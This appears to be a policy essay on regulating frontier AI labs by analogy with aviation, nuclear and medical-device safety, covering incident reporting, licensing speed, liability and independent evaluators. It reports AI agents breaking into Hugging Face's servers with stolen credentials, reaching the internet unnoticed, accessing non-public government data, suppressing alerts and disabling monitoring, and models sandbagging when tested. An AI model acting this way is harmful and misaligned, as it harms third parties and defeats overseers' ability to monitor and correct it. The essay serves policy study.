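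Legislators have tried to limit the cost to small firms. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts them from most of its duties, and the European code allows them simpler ways to comply. The code also allows other methods that are at least as safe, so a newcomer would not have to copy OpenAI or Anthropic. The threshold is risky because a small lab could one day train a very dangerous model, and a small operator can be the least careful one, as in the case of the Titan submersible.

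### Where the comparison with older industries holds

Kroll and colleagues reject the view that AI is too unusual for lessons from aircraft and reactors to apply. They argue that organisations have disasters for recurring reasons, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and managers who do not want bad news, and that all of these are common in the technology industry. They also warn against standards that companies can easily game and compliance that is only symbolic. Their argument is convincing about the organisations, but they set aside the danger of losing control over future AI, which is what worries many of the labs' critics most. For that danger, it helps to consider each of the main differences between AI labs and older industries separately.

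| In many older industries | At AI labs | Tools that still work | Tools that work badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers know most ways the equipment can fail | They know how tests and networks fail, but not how a new model might | Prescriptive rules for containment and monitoring | A fixed checklist for a model's behaviour |
| Small accidents are frequent and recorded | They are frequent, but labs do not have to publish most of them | Incident reporting, including near misses | Waiting for deaths or injuries |
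| The product changes slowly | New models appear within months | Rules for the company, new checks after each major change | Licence reviews that take years |
| An accident badly damages the operator | Outsiders may bear most of the harm | Liability for moderate harm, limits set in advance | Relying on the lab's self-interest |
| Regulators have experts of their own | Labs have most of the experts, computing power and unreleased models | Independent evaluators with full access | Judging long documents from outside |

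Rules can guard against known kinds of failure even when nobody can predict the next accident. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness to get into Hugging Face's servers, and nobody could have put that exact route on a checklist. But the failures that let them reach the internet unnoticed were more ordinary. Governments could require labs to isolate dangerous tests, keep logs that agents cannot change, and have someone able to stop a test at any hour. Britain's requirement for pipeline valves after the Piper Alpha explosion was the same kind of rule.

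Unlike other equipment, such as a relief valve, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being inspected. The European code accounts for the possibility that a model could detect a test and deliberately perform worse. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A safety case for a model therefore needs evidence from normal use as well as from tests, and monitoring that the model cannot tamper with.

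**Small accidents.** The 80 incidents at OpenAI suggest that labs now have enough small failures to learn from. According to the complaint, one of them occurred in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. Labs lack a common definition of an incident and a place to send reports. Incident counts alone would be misleading, because a lab that improves its monitoring will find more incidents. It is also unknown whether fewer small incidents would mean less risk of a catastrophe.

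Incident reports help only if someone takes them seriously. Kroll and colleagues describe how the Therac-25, a radiation machine, killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s, partly because people trusted its design too much and discounted the first incidents.

Older licensing regimes suit products that change slowly. After 1971, American regulators took 82 months on average to review a reactor licence. In Gan's scenario, a lab's computing power doubles every six months, so it would grow about 13,000-fold in that time, and the model would be obsolete by the end of the review. A regulator can keep up more easily by checking things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, how the lab pays its risk assessors and whether anyone follows up on incidents. It would still need to reassess a model after a large change. Boeing failed to reassess its MCAS flight-control software after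 such a change.

**Harm to the operator.** A refinery explosion destroys the owner's refinery, and an idle reactor earns its owner nothing. OpenAI, by contrast, said the July attack did not affect its own customers' data or its services, while Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments.

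Shavell's analysis implies that liability gives a lab an incentive to prevent harm only up to what the lab is worth, and insurers would have little data to set premiums. For the largest dangers, a government has to set conditions before a lab trains or releases a model.

The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers because it had too few of its own, and an AI regulator is likely to have an even greater shortage of experts. It may also lack the computing power to repeat a lab's tests. It will therefore have to rely partly on people inside the labs, which makes their independence more important than it was at Boeing. The European code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the lab. If a public body chose the evaluators, paid them from a levy on all the labs and received their reports directly, it would avoid the worst weakness of delegated oversight, which is the evaluators'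 dependence on the company they assess. The public body would still need a few experts of its own to understand the reports, and the legal power to delay a model if a report was unfavourable.
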